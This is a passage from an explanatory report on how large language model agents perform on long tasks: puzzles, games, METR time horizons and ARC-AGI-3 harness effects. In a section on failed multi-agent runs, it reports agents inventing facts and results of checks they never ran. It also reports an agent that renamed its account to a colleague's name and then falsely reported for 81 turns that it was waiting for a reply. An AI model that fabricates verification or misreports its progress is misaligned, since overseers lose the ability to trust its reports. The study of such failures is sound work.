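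In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi in a full closed loop, where the models made one move per tool call and the environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Both models began to fail at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck repeating themselves, and with eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence they had already tried. The result comes from single runs of two older models. The models may also have memorised whole solutions from their training data, which would help them more when writing one long answer than when making one move at a time.

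Neither study describes giving the models the algorithm, so they had to choose moves as well as carry them out. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did supply it. Their system works as follows:

1. Each call to the model contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. It asks for one move and the position that results.
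2. The software discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such replies tend to contain other mistakes.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It puts the winning position into the next call.

With this system, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, solved 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

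Voting is powerful when errors are rare and independent. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The correct answer then gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run has about a 99.9% chance of success, compared with practically none without voting. Majority voting barely helped in the running-sum task, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

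The Tower of Hanoi studies can be set side by side:

| | No algorithm in the prompt | Algorithm in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution in one reply | Fails from about 8 disks (Shojaee and colleagues) | Fails from about 8 disks (Shojaee and colleagues) |
| New prompt with the current position | Fails from about 8 disks (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Solves 20 disks, with voting (Meyerson and colleagues) |

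The comparison is rough because the models differ and only one system used voting. But voting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the eight-disk puzzle about three times in four without voting. The algorithm and a fresh start worked together, but neither was enough alone. This suggests that the models had trouble both with choosing moves and with carrying out a known procedure in one long reply.

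Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. If larger puzzles make models err earlier in a long reply, it is probably not because the individual moves are harder.

### Steps that fail every time

Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studies a case where it isn't, using the puzzle Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n = 13. The prompt contained the strategy, and in each call the model had to give a single move and the new board.

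Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. On those steps, they usually picked the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, with one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. Taking more votes still produced the wrong board. One such step is enough to ruin a run, as in Yang and colleagues' text games.

Starting a little earlier often fixed the problem. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models predict eight steps ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions from the current and previous positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 11 when each call covered only one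 step.

GPT-5.2 also tended to stay correct once its first predicted step was correct. Just as a history of mistakes can hurt a model, a history of correct steps can evidently help it, so deleting all history also removes that benefit.

### Execution when the agent must also choose

Many of these errors could not occur in an ordinary game or simulated house. The environment keeps track of the board, so an agent that miscounts a row of checkers sees the true row on its next turn. The agent still has to track whatever the observation leaves out, such as which rooms it has searched or how far it has got in its plan.

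Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in such environments by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They searched for runs where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until it failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants.

These figures are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, because it is often unclear whether a step in such a task was correct. They also cover cases where agents followed inefficient plans or blamed the wrong cause for a failure. An agent that rephrases the same useless search ten times may be copying its earlier attempts, or it may have no better idea. Only a test with altered histories could distinguish these explanations, and the estimate doesn't come from such a test.

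For short tasks, execution errors seem too rare to explain many failures. At the error rate implied by Claude 4 Sonnet's running-sum result, a 25-step task would go wrong about once in 80 attempts. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 failed about half of the gridworld plans of that length in LLM-BabyBench, where it had to find the route itself. Adding numbers differs from moving around a room, but the gap in failure rates is very large.

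Execution matters more as tasks get longer and mistakes get harder to undo. It also matters more for models that answer without reasoning, which can lose track of a simple sum within 15 turns. Giving agents a correct plan for each ALFWorld task and counting the remaining failures would measure more directly how much execution matters.

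## Records of long runs in games and at work

Researchers can give an agent a plan, a map or a list of rules to remove one difficulty and study another, but in a complete game the agent has to read each observation, find out what the prompt leaves out, choose a goal, remember what it has done and avoid fatal mistakes, often over hundreds or thousands of steps. Records of such runs show the combined effect of these difficulties, but they rarely show which of them caused a failure.

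### Six games in BALROG

Paglieri and colleagues chose games for BALROG that differ greatly in length and difficulty:

| Game | What the agent does | Turns to complete | Time for a person to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows short instructions in a gridworld | about 10 | seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores and uses objects in a text adventure | about 100 | minutes |
| Baba Is AI | Pushes word blocks that change the rules | about 100 | hours |
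| MiniHack | Completes short tasks built from NetHack | about 100 | hours |
| Crafter | Gathers resources, makes tools and survives | about 1,000 | hours |
| NetHack | Fights its way down through a dungeon | 10,000 to 100,000 | years |

Paglieri and colleagues test models zero-shot, with a history that holds only the last 16 observations. BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI score 100 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, while TextWorld and Crafter give credit for partial progress. The NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the agent reaches. Each task is run 5 to 25 times. The games generate new layouts, so a model can't rely on a memorised solution.

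In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average across the six games, at 32.6%, followed by GPT-4o at 32.3%. The early reasoning model o1-preview had the best NetHack score, about 1.5%. No model solved any of MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform.

To have an even chance of surviving 100,000 steps of NetHack, an agent can make a fatal mistake on only about seven steps in a million.

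Some low scores had causes other than poor play. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0% on TextWorld because Google's software flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. Without TextWorld, its average would have been about 25% instead of 21%.

### Rotten food

In BALROG, GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly identified rotten food as very dangerous when the researchers asked it separately. Models also tended to end the game by leaving the dungeon soon after the start, although they could identify this as fatal. Some died from overeating despite advice against it in the prompt.

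Paglieri and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap, which Schmied and colleagues later measured in bandit problems. The deaths from rotten food are weaker evidence of such a gap than overeating and leaving the dungeon, which an agent can avoid without a long memory. To avoid rotten food, an agent has to know that the food in front of it is rotten as well as that rotten food is dangerous. In NetHack, a monster's corpse is often safe to eat at first and can be deadly after about 50 turns, but its name on the screen stays the same. An agent that sees only 16 past observations may have no record of when the monster died, so some of these deaths could come from the short history.

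In a TextWorld task, agents searching a house for a coin kept returning to rooms they had already searched and missed others entirely. Paglieri and colleagues describe this as a weakness in systematic exploration, but the agents' history held only the last 16 moves, so in longer searches they may also have lacked a record of which rooms they had searched.

### Baba Is You in 2026

Newer results exist for *Baba Is You*, the commercial puzzle game that inspired Baba Is AI. The rules appear on the board as words, such as "wall is stop". If the player pushes one of those words out of line, the rule is cancelled and the player can walk through walls.

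In August 2026, Migdał's *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* tested models on the game's own levels. Each model made three attempts at each of the eight introductory levels. Models that solved at least seven went on to the next stage, the Lake, and made one attempt at each of its 15 levels.

| Model | Introductory attempts solved | Lake levels solved | Time on the Lake | Cost of the Lake |
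|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 13 | 20 h 16 min | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 75% | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8 | 5 h 58 min | $58 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21% | did not qualify | | |

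None of the 14 models that reached the Lake solved its last level, Sunken Temple. The four best solved everything else.

*Baba Is You* is popular, so models may have read solutions during training. Migdał checked for this and found no sign of it. The models had more help than in BALROG, because they played through coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. These normally let a model write and run programs, so some solutions may have come from a search program. The harness also differed between models, which makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

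Weaker models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3.8 27B tried to work out a whole solution at once without exploring the board, while earlier Grok and Gemini Flash models took many actions with too little thought. Gemini 3.7 Flash made fewer moves than its predecessor, succeeded in all 24 introductory attempts compared with the predecessor's 88%, and cost $5 compared with $124.

A *Baba Is You* level shows the whole board and most of its rules. Solving it requires a lot of planning but little memory or search for hidden facts. The results are therefore good evidence that the best models of 2026 can plan solutions to difficult puzzles, but weaker evidence of how well they play games like NetHack.

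### Four worlds with hidden rules

*OdysseyArena*, from February 2026, has the opposite emphasis. Its four environments follow rules that the agent must discover by acting:

- In Turn On Lights, each switch can affect several lights, and the agent has 200 steps to turn them all on.
- In AI Trading, hidden factors move share prices, and the news gives hints about them. The score is the profit after 120 steps.
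- In Energy Dispatch, the agent has to meet a city's demand for electricity for 120 days. The output of wind and solar power follows hidden cycles, and repeated shortages or overspending end the run.
- In Repo System, the agent has 120 steps to install software packages so that a program runs. Installing one package can change or remove another.

Each environment has 30 tasks, and each model attempted every task four times. The table gives the average profit for AI Trading and the average success rate for the other environments.

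| | Turn On Lights | AI Trading | Energy Dispatch | Repo System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | +93% | 25% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44% | +68% | 30% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | +17% | 23% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | +33% | 11% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% | +9% | 0% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 28% | +23% | 0% | 18% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average than people on Energy Dispatch, an exception to the researchers' conclusion that even the strongest models remain far below people. People were less consistent than the model there, but they solved 60% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 37% for the model.

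The leading models solved almost every task in Turn On Lights when the prompt included the hidden rules, so they could choose the right switches once they knew how the lights worked. Most of their failures came from not discovering those rules. Extra steps helped little, as success rates levelled off after an early period of exploration.

### Sorting failed runs by hand

The researchers also read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and sorted them by cause. A run could have several.

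| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | 38 | 81% |
| Failure to use information from earlier in the run | 27 | 57% |
| Repeated invalid actions | 13 | 28% |
| Poor planning | 2 | 4% |

The counts add up to 80, so the average run had 1.7 causes, and at least 18 runs had both an exploration problem and a memory problem. These two are hard to separate because an agent that forgets what a switch did has to test it again, which looks like unsystematic exploration in the record.

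The harness may have caused part of the memory problem. It kept past actions and results in the prompt but removed the model's earlier reasoning. If the model worked out in step 30 that one switch controls three lights, it had to work this out again from the raw history in step 31. Pai and Xian found that a different model succeeded far less often when their harness similarly removed its reasoning.

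The low count of planning failures is also weaker evidence that the agent can plan than it seems. A run that fails because the agent never learns the rules doesn't test whether it could have planned with them. The experiment with known rules does test this for Turn On Lights, but planning may be harder in the other environments.

People can easily disagree about where a run went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had the language model Claude find the first harmful error in 88 failed runs where human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude and the annotators chose the same step in 45% of runs and were within one step in 59%. On the longer type of run, they were within one step only 45% of the time. They were looking for slightly different things, since the first harmful error need not be the decisive one. But with this much room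 for interpretation, 38 out of 47 supports little more than the claim that exploration failures were common. The difference between 27 and 13 could easily change with another set of readers.

### Practising a board game

To test whether models improve with practice, as people usually do, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had them play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test has 21 objectives, and an experienced player takes two to four hours to play through it once. Epoch AI gave the agents the rulebook, a card database and a map, let them keep notes from one playthrough to the next, and told them that only the last playthroughs would count.

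Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives.

The models were particularly bad at avoiding fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck of 24, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The published figures fit a simple formula, in which the player also uses up one card per round:

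rounds per day = 24 / (fatigue per round + 1)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models pursued objectives without first dealing with threats. No single move was fatal, but together these moves left them with about half as many rounds as an expert.

Players choose a background, a specialty and a role for their deck, which gives 32 basic combinations, and a strong deck can score twice as much as a weak one. The models also tried too few of these combinations, though they could have used most of their playthroughs to experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1.

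Too little exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. A guide with an experienced player's advice helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later version with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests the models had trouble turning general advice into moves.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, while other leading models gained two to three. GPT-6 Astra's average was higher than the median person's in a group of 13, and leading models occasionally matched the best person, who completed all 21 objectives.

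GPT-6 Astra and the best human player both found a way to use one card to largely avoid the problems of fatigue and travel. Earlier models had also used the card, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card because the test was meant to measure broader learning, and GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from runs without it.

Scores also depended on when the harness replaced an agent's long context with a summary. When it did this at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower. The timing of these summaries can therefore matter about as much as the first strategy guide did. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI decided not to force agents to tidy their notes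 because it considers good note-taking part of the ability it wants to measure.

### Software tasks that take people a week

At the time when models were getting nowhere with a board game, they were already completing software projects that take people many hours. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

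1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, with tools such as a command line.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each human completion time.
4. The time horizon is the point where this chance is 50%.

In March, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of difficult tasks. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra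 can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

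A time horizon measured in hours also can't be converted into a number of steps. METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people, because they can write a program in one go instead of building it up gradually. A task that takes a person a week may therefore require far fewer decisions from an agent than a game of NetHack.

The results also don't fit the simple formula for compounding error, which assumes that every step carries the same risk of error. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main cause of failure, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most tasks of similar length. What a task required evidently affected GPT-5's success more than the task's length did.

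### Where errors enter

METR's horizons measure how often agents succeed but don't show how they fail. In the study mentioned above, Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six systems in which several language-model agents work together. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions using the web, files and code. Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the first harmful error occurred, when the failure became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted the error before then.

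In the 88 runs where the timing could be compared, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never carried out. In 11%, an agent misread or forgot an observation.

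The agents often had the information they needed to notice the mistake:

| | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The record contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 |
| An agent received this evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but Wang and colleagues found no run in which this fully removed the error. The new plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon ended up in a similar loop.

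This last result is less striking than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed and fixed its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore shows what unrepaired errors look like, but not how often agents repair their errors. The errors also appear early partly because Claude had instructions to record the earliest fault that led to the failure.

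The errors also didn't always come from an agent. The study searched all 58 runs of one system in the public dataset and found that a content filter had stopped 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The original annotators had blamed most of these failures on an agent that had nothing to do with the crash.

A mistake can persist without causing any error message, as it did in one run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns was valid, and nothing in the environment forced the agent to reconsider. A harness can add a check that does. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a separate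 auditor that inspects the results after each subtask.

### Why coding and games are different tests

A model could do a week's programming and still lose a game that a person learns in an afternoon. The two tasks differ in several ways besides length.

Models have had far more relevant practice at programming than at games. Companies train them by reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and this has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers* because few models would have seen it. Reading about a game doesn't replace practice, since models that could answer questions about NetHack still died early when they played it.

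*OdysseyArena* allows a rough comparison between two environments with hidden rules, Turn On Lights and Repo System. Only Repo System resembles ordinary programming. GPT-5 succeeded 28% of the time in Turn On Lights and 63% in Repo System, although it had fewer steps in Repo System. People did about equally well in both. However, gpt-oss-120b did better in Turn On Lights.

Coding agents also benefit from tools. They can write a script to do a thousand repetitive steps, and their files preserve their work even if the context runs out, whereas a BALROG agent has to choose every action itself. But tools can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI also let its agents run code and use Claude Code or Codex, and neither made a significant difference. Code helps when a program can do the difficult part, such as searching for a route through a known maze, but it helps less when the agent doesn't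 know which facts matter.

Programming also tends to reveal mistakes quickly. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, and the error message may name the faulty line. In *Earthborne Rangers*, a careless move loses the player a few cards, and the effect appears hours later as a low score that could have many causes. The same difference appears in work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and the staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

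A programmer can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file, whereas death in NetHack is permanent and Energy Dispatch ends after repeated shortages. But undoing a step helps only if the agent knows which step was wrong. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault lay in a plan, an instruction or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have failed again after returning to an earlier state.

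Not all software work has these advantages to the same degree. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a real project may depend on old conversations and unwritten preferences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than automatic tests, judged the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as computer use and self-driving, and found that horizons also vary between fields. A horizon of one working week for software therefore doesn't imply a similar horizon for an unfamiliar game.

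## ARC-AGI-3, where the rules must be discovered

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test how well AI systems adapt to games they have never seen. OdysseyArena also hides its rules, but its agents know their goal. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March to 100% in November, partly because the models improved and partly because a new harness let them keep their memory.

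### The games and their human testers

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games in which the player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action per turn. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. The board does not change between turns. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as pictures of keys, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

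Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player may win by luck. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

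Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it reports that humans score 100%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

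### Scoring by action efficiency

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. If the human baseline is 10 actions, the formula gives these scores:

| Agent's actions | h / a | Level score |
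|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2, capped at 1.15 | 132% |

The paper gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but the printed formula squares the capped ratio, which makes the maximum 132%. The first row is the paper's example, though it couldn't happen in an official test because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%.

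Later levels count more toward a game's score. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score and the fifth makes up 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, and the final result is the average score over all games.

An agent that wins all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, while one that wins the first three levels with the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 40%. A low score can therefore result from completing few levels or from using too many actions.

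ARC Prize chose this measure to penalise blind trial and error. A small neural network won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions change the picture and then tried as many of them as it could.

### Below 1% in March 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The prompt contained only instructions for replying and a statement that the models were playing a game and had to win. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the benchmark as a measure of the gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore and adapt.

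An earlier result had suggested that the harness mattered. Researchers at Duke University had built one that let a model search its own history with Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the boards well enough, which the TR87 result supports. It also concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The TR87 result counts against that second conclusion, because the researchers had designed their harnesses for three other games.

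### Correct observations, wrong theories

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. People then checked the agents' findings.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the board. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the container by step 4 and the one that applied paint by step 6. It never combined the two, and scored 0%.

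ARC Prize calls this a false world model, but Opus 4.7's predictions about these two actions were correct. It seems not to have worked out the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent also has to work out what counts as winning, whereas on the grids with a hidden reward it started with the goal of finding a cell.

Both models also mistook new games for games they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and spent its actions testing rules that ls20 doesn't have. Misleading names had a similar effect in Austin and colleagues' bandit tasks, where models kept choosing the action that sounded best and hardly tested the others.

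### A level won by luck

The game ka59 shows how a wrong theory can survive success. Its first level has two characters and two target outlines.

| | What Opus 4.7 believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A click teleports the active character | Won in 37 actions |
| Level 2, which requires matching shapes and pushing | A click on each target fills it | Never solved |

Opus 4.7 was wrong about clicking, but the first level was easy enough to win anyway. It then based its strategy for the second level on the same mistake. It scored 2.04% on the game because the first level carries the least weight.

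ARC Prize notes that the second character is switchable, so a click probably passes control from one character to the other. That could easily look like teleporting, because either way the player ends up controlling a character in a new place. Opus 4.7 could have told the two apart by clicking once and checking whether a character was still in the old place.

Such a test seemed unnecessary because the agent had won. An agent that reaches the goal in the nine-step key-and-door task has finished, but in ka59 it also needs to know why it won, because it needs that knowledge for the next level.

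GPT-5.5 failed at ka59 in a different way. It identified the two targets and the switchable character but never settled on a plan that used them. The two models also differed on ar25, a game about mirrored movement. Opus 4.7 recognised the mirror almost at once and won the first level. In the second, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then started inferring rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but repeatedly considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

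According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 settled confidently on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, and its replays came from a separate mode that prompted the model to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. That prompt alone could make a model list more possibilities.

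### How the harness erased the models' memory

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July, OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

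A board has 4,096 cells, so that history holds at most 42 boards, even at one character per cell. If the harness treated Opus 4.7 the same way, the first level of ar25 had disappeared from its prompt long before step 227.

OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it didn't publish separate scores for the two settings. But the model was the same in both tests, so the original harness had clearly prevented it from using some of its ability.

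This also casts doubt on the contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. If Opus 4.7 kept its reasoning and GPT-5.5 did not, Opus 4.7 would be more likely to stick to one theory and GPT-5.5 to start again each turn, which is the difference ARC Prize attributed to the models.

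Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

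### From 8% to 100%

These are some of the scores in the ARC-AGI-3 column of ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't give the harness, so the last column here comes from other reports where they cover the run.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard, max effort |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard, high effort |
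| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter, high effort, $18,817 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% | not given |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | not given |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | not given |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not given |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not given |
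| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

Not every new model improved this much. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

The most detailed results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran the model on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
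|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. One explanation is that with the Standard harness, the model used much of the extra effort to rebuild an understanding of the game that it had already reached on an earlier turn. It is unclear why the model did worse with low effort than with none.

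In the bottom row, reasoning was switched off, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. The adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game itself.

Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%, so its 97.72% on the results page must come from another harness, presumably the adapter.

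The harness can't explain the whole rise, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely shared comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold increase in two months. When both models kept their reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones.

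### Acting efficiently once the rules are clear

At max effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could solve the games. Instead, its staff found that a frontier model tends either to miss how a game works or to understand it and act about as efficiently as people do.

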